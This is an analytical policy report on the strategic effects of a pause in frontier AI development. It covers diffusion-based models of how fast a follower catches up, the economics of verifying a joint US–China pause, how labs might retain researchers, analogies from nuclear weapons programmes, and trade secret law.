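Once a leader pauses, its best model stops improving and becomes cheaper for followers to match. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A leader that stops training no longer benefits from cheaper chips and better methods, while its followers still do. Secrecy slows the followers, but Fogelson and colleagues note that they keep gaining as long as the field shares at least some of its progress.

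*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts America's raw lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China would therefore take longer to cover the same ground than the United States did, which seems odd if copying is easier than discovering.

### Own research and diffusion

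The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the difference by splitting the follower's progress into two parts:

follower's speed = a + δG

G is the gap in capability between leader and follower. The follower gains a fixed amount, a, each month from its own research. It gains the rest by diffusion, through all routes together, picking up a share δ of the remaining gap each month. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in the equation of Mertens and colleagues.) The catch-up time, T*, follows in three steps:

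1. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG).
2. If the gap is G₀ on the day of the halt, then after t months it is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. The follower draws level when G(t) = 0, which means that e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

On the day of the halt, the follower is getting u times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research.

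Before the halt, a follower keeping pace with the leader moved at speed a + δG₀, so the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is 1 without diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important.

The raw lead is the time the follower would take to catch up at its old speed, which already includes the benefit of having a lot to copy. As the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy, and it covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. In this version of the model, a follower that was only keeping pace before the leader stopped takes at least as long as the raw lead to catch up.

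### A six-month lead that lasts a year

Suppose the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time twelve, so the ratio is 2. That requires u to be about 3.9 and δ about 0.13, which means that the follower picks up 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion then provides u/(1 + u), or 80 per cent, of its progress on the day of the halt. If one unit of capability is what the leader used to gain in a month, the chase goes like this:

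| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Gain per month from diffusion | Gain per month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight to close the other half. A leader that measured its lead after a short pause and assumed it would keep shrinking at the same rate would underestimate how long the lead would last.

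Gan's full model drops the simplifying assumption of constant speed. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles research speed, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. Better models also speed up research. The leader stops just after reaching a model that automates machine-learning engineering. Gan sets the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at twelve months. With these settings, δ is 10.6 per cent a month and diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

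The table gives the catch-up time in months under both versions. Gan reports the 14.9, and the other changes follow from the paper's equations.

| Change | Constant research speed | Accelerating research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Diffusion rate halved | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion rate doubled | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| No diffusion at all | 29.5 | 20.3 |
| Half the gap lost on the first day | 8.2 | 8.5 |

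Halving diffusion extends the lead by more than four months if the follower's research speed is constant, but by only 2.9 months in the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates as it catches up. Even if perfect secrecy stopped all diffusion, this acceleration would cut the lead from 30 months to about 20.

Gan compares secrecy with restrictions on chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. The paper does not estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry them out, so it does not show that secrecy is the better option.

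The last row of the table is the model's closest approximation to a wave of departures, which does the most damage early in a pause. If senior researchers join the follower in the first week and bring half of the knowledge that separates the two labs, the leader loses about four months of its twelve, roughly as much as if the diffusion rate had doubled for the whole pause. If they leave six months later and bring half of what is still secret, the leader loses about two and a half months at constant speed, because the follower has already picked up much of the knowledge by other routes.

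Recruits can also make the follower's own research more productive, which raises its research speed a instead of shrinking the gap G. In the constant-speed formula, for a given diffusion rate, the length of the lead depends only on the ratio of G to a, so doubling a shortens the lead as much as halving G.

### If the leader slows down instead

If the leader keeps some research going at a lower speed, ν, the gap moves towards a resting level of (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least as high as a, the follower never overtakes, because its own research is no faster than the leader's and diffusion fades as the gap narrows.

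In the constant-speed example, a leader that works at half its old speed sees its lead shrink from six units to 2.2 and then hold steady. But if that leader then stopped completely, the follower would draw level in less than seven months, compared with twelve if the leader had stopped at the outset. A leader that works at a tenth of its old speed progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and the follower passes it after about 16 months.

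In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research but can stay ahead with just 0.86 per cent. When both sides have equally capable AI models, the follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, which the leader can match with very few chips. If the leader spends 0.5 per cent on research and 25 per cent on safety work, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

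A leader that is barely ahead has little time to react if something goes wrong. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require labs to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving models. In Gan's simulation of such a split, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months. Under a monthly limit on risk, which slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, it falls as low as 1.5 months.

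A temporary halt shrinks the lead less in the long run than the first table might suggest. After three months, roughly the longest wait Amodei has proposed, the gap in the constant-speed example falls from 6 to 3.5. If the leader then returns to full speed, the gap widens, because a follower with less to copy moves more slowly. A year later the gap is back to 5.5.

The AI Futures Project thinks that an American slowdown would also slow China, which would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. It argues that American companies are far from secure against state spies, so if they raced ahead, China could steal the most advanced models soon after American labs built them. A country that slowed down and used the time to improve security would, in Gan's terms, give up some of the gap now to get a lower δ later, and it might end up with a larger lead at the stage where it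 matters most.

### Why leaks make a joint pause harder to keep

If both countries stop capability research, the gap between them stays the same, but either could secretly start again. If the follower does, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. The time available shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later has more of them. In Gan's full model, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme would therefore be fast enough if it started on the first day, but too slow if it started a year later.

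Gan then uses invented values to work out how likely detection must be to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 in an open race, which follows if inspectors catch the cheating in time. If the chance of that is 32 per cent, cheating is worth an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. The less time inspectors have, the more intensive and expensive their work must be to keep the chance that high.

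Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on inspections. At the inspection price Gan assumes, the agreement becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time a cheat would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months. Halving the price delays that point to month 31.8, while at double the price the two countries never sign.

Leaks before or during the pause shorten the time available. If half the gap leaks at the outset, a cheating follower needs 8.5 months to catch up instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 40 per cent more inspection from the first day. By Gan's equations, the agreement then lasts six or seven months instead of almost nineteen. Losing half the gap has about the same effect as doubling the follower's research capacity, and because that doubling takes a year in the model, the agreement ends about a year sooner.

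Such leaks are hard to police. The pause in Gan's model also forbids countries to adopt methods that would improve their AI systems, but a follower can collect methods without training anything. Inspectors who count chips and check data centres would find nothing wrong, because the knowledge would be in notes and recruits' heads until the follower used it.

Two countries with similar numbers of chips have the same difficulty even without a leak. Gan models this case by keeping the six-month lag, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader, and assuming no diffusion. The follower then catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main case, which is more than either country will pay for.

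If the two countries are equally capable, one that cheats is ahead as soon as it makes any progress. An agreement can work only if a country gains nothing from cheating until it has a large lead. If that lead must equal the progress the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed, the agreement holds for about a year. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the countries never sign.

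If both sides make a verified promise to do the same safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and ends at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would instead make all research public, giving up secrecy to make checking easier. Another proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that advances in development methods could make the agreement less effective.

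The agreement's dates are much less reliable than the explanation for why the time shrinks. Gan says no evidence guides two of the main values, the worth of survival and the worth of strategic control. The calculation also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the paused leader and still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced stage first. Being overtaken is therefore a threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

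### How reliable is the twelve-month figure?

Gan takes both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which presents them as judgements. The group thought China would need longer than six months to catch up because it believed much of China's progress came from distillation and American methods. Gan's model converts the difference between the two numbers into a diffusion share of about 80 per cent, so that share is a more precise statement of the group's belief, not independent evidence for it.

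The share is also sensitive to the raw lead. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, the constant-speed formula gives these results:

| Raw lead (months) | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if diffusion halves (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 18.6 |
| 6 | 80% | 16.3 |
| 8 | 58% | 14.5 |
| 9 | 45% | 13.8 |

Measurements of the raw lead do not show which row is right. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag is growing, the catch-up time would probably change too.

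No leading country has stopped, so nobody has observed a catch-up time. The closest substitute is a projection in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). In July 2026, Chinese models were about six months behind by the trend on Epoch AI's index. The post projected that they would match the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release.

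These figures are 1.4 to 1.8 times the raw lead, not far from Gan's factor of two, but for a different reason. The projection extends the trend of Chinese models while American labs are still advancing and giving them things to copy, and the target was an unusually strong model. Reaching a fixed target can evidently take longer than the raw lead suggests, but the projection does not show that diffusion fades when a leader halts.

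Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying, and its steady lag is not enough to show which explanation is right. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that distillation explains such a consistent lag better than independent innovation does. But Gan's equation produces a steady lag from any kind of diffusion, including papers and hiring. It also produces one with no diffusion at all if the follower has half the leader's computing power and both grow at the same rate.

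Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors are at least as important, including their own innovation. Some of these factors, such as hacking and insider theft, would count as diffusion in Gan's model, so her view is compatible with a high share for diffusion. In the blog post *America First*, mtslive calls for a measure of how much each non-American release depends on American models. Without such a measure, the 81 per cent remains an assumption.

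The share is also compatible with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that computing power accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, because better methods count for much more when a follower is chasing a level that someone else has already reached. In an older post, the AI Futures Project argues that the race comes down to compute and that algorithmic secrets leak all the time, partly because companies hire their rivals' researchers and question them. If methods spread that easily, the leaders' main remaining advantage is their chips.

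The model's twelve-month figure is harder to reconcile with actual chip counts. Gan notes that the follower in the model does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. Parrack's ratios imply far higher shares, about 11 per cent for China as a whole and 29 per cent for a leading Chinese lab.

If the follower's research speed were proportional to its chips, and the lag stayed at six months, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 8.4 months for the country and 6.9 for the lab. Diffusion would provide roughly half of the country's initial progress and a quarter of the lab's. Chinese labs may get less research out of each chip than American ones, for example because they have to adapt their software to Huawei's hardware, but they would have to get far less to justify the 1.7 per cent. With a six-month lead, a catch-up time of seven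 to nine months fits the chip counts better than twelve.

A lower diffusion share would also make secrecy less valuable. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China suggests that closing loopholes in chip controls and curbing distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Gan's model cannot confirm that figure, which is a raw lead and comes from a company with a stake in both policies. The model does suggest that if the follower already does most of its own research, most of any such gain would have to come from the chip controls.

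The model has no separate term for staff. It treats diffusion as a smooth flow proportional to the gap, but people leave in groups, often for reasons unrelated to the size of the lead. A team that moves together may also bring more than its members would one at a time. A pause might cause departures, which would raise δ just when the leader needs it to be low, but Gan keeps δ constant whether the leader is racing or has stopped.

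The model also has only one leader and one follower, so it fits a national halt better than a pause by a single lab. If OpenAI stopped alone, a Chinese follower could keep learning from Anthropic and Google, so the flow of know-how to it would not shrink as it approached OpenAI's level. An American rival with as many chips as OpenAI and a six-month lag could catch up in the 4.4 months Gan calculates, even if it learned nothing from OpenAI.

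## Would researchers leave a paused lab, and what would keep them?

Nobody has published a count of the researchers who left OpenAI because of its 2026 halts, or who stayed because of them. The halts were probably too short to show an effect. OpenAI was training its models again within weeks, and changing jobs means finding an offer, negotiating and often waiting for shares to vest.

The departures that reporters noticed were mostly of people who worked on safety. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its first pause, lists four people who had recently left: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. In September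 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that employee resignations were among the events that preceded this change of tone. Freedman was judging from outside the company, but the little evidence available suggests that a lab can also lose staff by not pausing.

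### What a pause takes away

Axios reports that top researchers say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A pause threatens all three, and a rival lab that is still training models can offer them.

OpenAI has already lost people over computing power. Its researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees, says that people who did not work on language models often had requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. People close to him said that leadership rejected appeals for more computing power and staff. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research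 officer, disputed the overall account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute.

Tworek lost out to colleagues whose projects the leadership preferred. In a pause, everyone working on the largest models loses access at the same time, which may be easier to accept.

OpenAI's security restrictions in the summer of 2026 left few of its chips idle for long. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply in late July while teams adapted to the restrictions of the first halt. On 7 August the company put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable new model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the GPUs (AI chips) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models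 had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the comparison, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

Researchers could therefore keep experimenting, though on weaker models. A government order or an agreement between labs might prevent this, because it would probably cover those experiments too.

Axios reports that some researchers also think their expertise will earn a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's own figures support this concern. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every working day of human labour. A researcher who expects to earn that premium for only two more years will not want to spend one of them waiting for a pause to end.

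Losing influence can drive out even very senior researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left after 12 years when the company asked him to report to Alexandr Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," LeCun told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web. In a pause, security staff, executives or regulators decide which experiments may run, and some researchers would resent that just as much.

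### Why some would rather stay

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two labs. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and some insiders say the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Others think the problems are fixable. Researchers also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a pause would be evidence to them that this fear was wrong.

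A paused lab may lose people who mainly want to build the next model, while people who are afraid of that model may leave a lab that carries on. A follower could learn from both groups, since some safety methods also make models more useful. People who run the largest training jobs have rarer knowledge, and they would have the least to do in a pause.

Whether researchers leave probably depends more on whether rival labs keep racing than on anything the paused lab does. If all the leading labs paused together, none of them could lure a frustrated researcher with a bigger training run. A lab might still hire people for what they know, so that it could restart faster, but it would have less to offer them. If only one lab paused, every competitor could offer its researchers the work it had forbidden.

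### Shares that pay only those who stay

AI companies pay senior researchers largely in shares. An employee typically receives a grant of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. This keeps people in place, and a rival that wants to hire them usually has to replace the shares they would lose. A retention bonus works similarly, but the company pays it in cash to those who are still there on a given date.

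Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Two months later it dropped the rule that new employees had to work six months before their first shares vested. The change made recruiting easier but also reduced what new employees would lose by leaving early.

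A stock market listing makes shares much easier to sell. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

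Insiders cannot yet sell most of these shares because of a lock-up, an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell for a period after a listing. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company considered longer lock-ups than usual before the listing. The company was also working on a plan to let shareholders sell some stock in the listing itself.

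A lock-up does not keep anyone at the company, because an employee who resigns normally keeps any vested shares and can sell them when the lock-up ends. After that, many of Anthropic's staff will be able to afford to retire, start a company or work for whomever they like. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. Less than three weeks later, it is too early to know whether they will happen.

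Axios reports that some researchers wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before the company went public, and that Amodei worried about people joining for the money and not the mission. People who joined for the money are probably the most likely to leave if a pause lowers the share price.

Staff at a listed company can also see what a pause costs them. Investors in a private company set its value every few months or years, but a public share price can react within minutes of an announcement. Share prices can also swing for reasons unrelated to a pause. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, they opened at $111.50, and two days later they closed at $88.30, 21 per cent below the opening price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Now that the company is listed, its employees would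 bear part of that cost, which gives them a financial reason to argue against a long pause.

Google and Meta have long been publicly traded, so their employees can sell shares soon after they vest. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary. Meta has relied on large offers. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly received a package of $1.5 billion over six years. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that rivals offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was competing for the same people and had a reason to make Meta look reckless.

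### What it costs to match an offer

Suppose a researcher's unvested shares pay $4 million a year. The lab pauses and its share price falls by a quarter, so the same shares now pay $3 million. A rival offers $5 million.

| | Before the pause | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares vesting each year | $4 million | $3 million |
| Rival's offer | $5 million | $5 million |
| Gap per researcher | $1 million | $2 million |
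| Cost of closing the gap for 200 researchers | $200 million a year | $400 million a year |

Half of the $400 million is not due to the pause, because the rival was already offering more. A large lab could afford the full $400 million. OpenAI's revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), so that would be about 1 per cent of it. A start-up could not pay this for long. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, which this bill alone would use up in five years. Fortune observes that new labs founded by star researchers cannot match the big companies' pay deals.

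The lab could pay in shares instead of cash. It would have to raise each researcher's grant by two-thirds, from $3 million to $5 million at the lower share price. If the price recovered after the pause, those shares would be worth about $6.7 million a year, so staff who expected a recovery would have a good reason to wait. The shares would be much less attractive to someone who thinks the lab will permanently lose its lead because of the pause.

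Matching outside offers becomes much more expensive at the top of the market. Meta reportedly offered some recruits up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Matching that for 200 people would cost the paused lab $14.4 billion a year on top of their existing shares. Meta could not easily make such offers to 200 people either, since they would take about a third of the $43.6 billion in free cash flow it reported for 2025. Offers of this size therefore go to a few people, and the paused lab has to decide which of its staff it cannot do without. Raising pay only for those with an outside offer would give everyone else a reason to seek one.

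If a retention bonus is paid when training restarts, the staff who decide whether the new model is safe will have a financial incentive to restart early. If it is paid on a fixed date, many people may leave soon after that date. Several smaller payments, some of them after the planned restart, would reduce both problems.

### The recruits Meta could not keep

Meta's 2025 hiring drive is a good test of what very high pay can do, since hardly any company had ever paid researchers so much. By late August two of the recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). A third researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, praised the lab's talent and computing power but still resigned, saying "I felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

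Business Insider counted at least eight people leaving Meta's superintelligence team, including engineers and a senior product leader, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree*. Some had worked at Meta for years, so not all of them were expensive new recruits. A Meta spokesperson said it was normal for some people to stay in their current job during an intense recruiting process.

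After Meta hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI, Zhao threatened to go back and signed the paperwork to do so, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. Meta then gave Zhao the title of chief AI scientist, though it says Zhao had a leadership role from the start. If the newspaper is right, higher status persuaded Zhao to stay after money had not been enough.

Pay may still help keep researchers, despite these departures. Most of Meta's recruits stayed through the first two months, and Meta had persuaded them to leave OpenAI, presumably in part with money. But some people left even though Meta was racing, had plenty of chips and paid more than anyone else. A paused lab would have to keep its staff without the appeal of racing.

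A paused lab would also lose some people whatever it did. The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67 per cent of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78 per cent, but doesn't say over what period. A lab that blamed every resignation during a pause on the pause would overestimate the damage.

### Moving people to safety work

To keep its researchers, a paused lab can offer them different work instead of more money. Much of their skill transfers. Someone who builds tasks for reinforcement learning knows how models cheat on them and can look for ways to prevent it. Engineers who keep large training systems running can build sealed environments for running risky models. People who design tests of models' abilities can design tests of dangerous behaviour.

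OpenAI needed all of these skills in its first halt. It isolated its training systems from the internet, attacked its own defences to find weak points, and extended its monitoring of models. It also trained models to be more honest about their actions and to exploit fewer faults in their rewards. Much of this substantial engineering work would have interested a good researcher.

People who specialise in pretraining at the largest scale have fewer kinds of work to move to during a pause. Some could study how bad behaviour first appears in a model, or train small models to test safety ideas. Neither requires the skill that rivals would pay for, which is keeping an enormous training run going.

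Safety work also needs chips. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. But the company's GPU figures show only that researchers moved from Astra to other models, not that they moved to safety work. An outsider who sees a lab's chips running at full capacity during a pause cannot tell what the researchers are using them for.

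Researchers will judge a promise of resources by whether earlier promises were kept. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Former staff later told reporters that the team never received anything like that share. Jan Leike, who co-led it, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team, and later that year it also disbanded its AGI readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

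The third case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026, in the middle of the first halt, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Next Web makes a reasonable case for this arrangement, which puts risk analysts next to the people who build the systems. Someone moving from capabilities to safety might still wonder whether the new team would outlast the pause.

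The dismissals that followed the second halt probably did not reassure researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information and said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns. The three disputed this in a public letter. Whoever is right, a lab that wants staff to spend a pause looking for its failures needs them to believe they can report what they find.

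### Bomb designers without bomb tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Designers at its two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, had built their careers around these tests. The government gave the laboratories the new job of making sure, without exploding any warheads, that the ageing ones would still work.

The Stockpile Stewardship Program gave weapons designers some of the world's fastest supercomputers, new X-ray machines for filming mock explosions, and a giant laser at Livermore. By the late 1990s the United States was spending about $4.5 billion a year on its nuclear weapons complex, including factories as well as laboratories. The designers also kept their standing, because the laboratory directors have to report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable.

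When President Clinton backed a complete nuclear test ban in 1995, one condition was that the laboratories have modern facilities and programmes able to attract and retain scientists. Another was that the country stay able to resume testing.

The policy held the laboratories together, and their directors have vouched for the arsenal ever since without needing a nuclear test. The policy worked less well for the next generation of staff. In 1999, a commission ordered by Congress warned that the workforce was ageing and that the laboratories had to recruit in a tight labour market. Designers can also lose skills while keeping their jobs, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued.

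An AI lab could copy the weapons laboratories' new mission, better machines and formal responsibility, but not their lack of competition for staff. No other American company could lawfully hire a designer to build a bomb, and selling the knowledge abroad is a serious crime. Other nuclear powers had also stopped testing or were about to, so a designer who wanted to go back to the old work had almost nowhere to do it. The weapons laboratories are therefore a better model for an industry-wide halt than for one company that stops alone.

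### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

Russia's scientists had far weaker reasons to stay. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. *From Crisis to Transition*, a study based on focus groups with Russian nuclear physicists, mentions reports of physicists looking for work as tram operators and going on hunger strike. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

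In 1992 they and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The center paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research in their home countries, on subjects such as vaccines and radioactive waste. Over 17 years it granted more than $850 million to over 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. That is about $50 million a year, an eighth of the bill for the 200 researchers in the invented example.

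A paused AI lab differs from post-Soviet science mostly in what the scientists could earn elsewhere. In the early 1990s, a Russian scientist earned about $500 a year, so a private foundation could give a year's pay to more than 26,000 of them for about $13 million.

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants worked. They surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture that Ball gave on the results, has the details:

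| Group | Would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 21% |
| Received a Western grant | 12% |
| Applied without success, or never applied | 25% |

Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Having worked on weapons made no difference. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing than those with only Russian ones, so the source of funding seems to have mattered, as well as whether they had any.

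The survey does not quite prove Ball's conclusion that "the programs work". Western funders chose whom to support, and the scientists they chose may have had better contacts and prospects, and so less reason to consider North Korea. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants alone would have helped, but the 25 per cent figure also includes people who never applied. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because with half the sample in each group, 12 and 25 per cent average 18.5, not 21. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programmes, and the researchers asked people what they would consider, which is much easier than actually moving to North Korea.

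Ball and Gerber also missed the scientists who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy barred the two researchers from its institutes. The Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov reached such people in five closed nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) describes a worsening situation, with a high potential that a significant percentage of the experts would sell their services.

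Fewer Russian weapons scientists seem to have sold their secrets than people feared. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few had done so, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Less is known about biological weapons scientists. A Pentagon adviser said in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former laboratory director admitted that he had offered to sell his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, when he was desperate for work.

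The center's grants paid scientists to work as well as to stay, and 61 per cent of the survey's respondents said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged scientists to do more research with non-military uses. This supports giving a paused lab's staff serious safety projects as well as bonuses. But the Russian scientists chose between a small grant and poverty, whereas AI researchers can choose between several employers who all pay millions.

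A scientist who stays can still pass on what they know. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that by the late 1990s, the problem in the former Soviet states was more often local institutes training foreign specialists than scientists emigrating. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security.

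## Can the law stop departing researchers from using what they know?

If pay and interesting work fail to keep researchers, a lab can turn to the law. Trade secret law limits what people may take to a new employer. Their contracts may also include a non-compete clause, which bars them from working for a rival for a set period.

### Secrets and skills

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Acquiring, disclosing or using it by improper means is misappropriation, and the owner can ask a federal court for damages and an injunction, which is an order to stop. Researchers may still use their general skill, meaning whatever makes them good at the work, for any employer.

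In the English case Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), Fowler had been sales manager of a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He set up a rival business and used what he knew about the company's customers, delivery routes and prices. The Court of Appeal let him carry on. It held that employees must keep such information confidential while they work for a company, but that afterwards the duty covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity.

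A lab's training code is clearly a secret and the ability to write good code is clearly a skill, but much of what an AI researcher knows is harder to classify. A researcher may remember roughly how many practice problems a reasoning model needs, or which promising change to the training method failed. Courts can treat remembered information as a trade secret, including the knowledge that an expensive experiment did not work. But misuse is hard to prove, because someone who avoids repeating a failed experiment at a new lab leaves no trace, and may not know whether they did so from memory or judgement.

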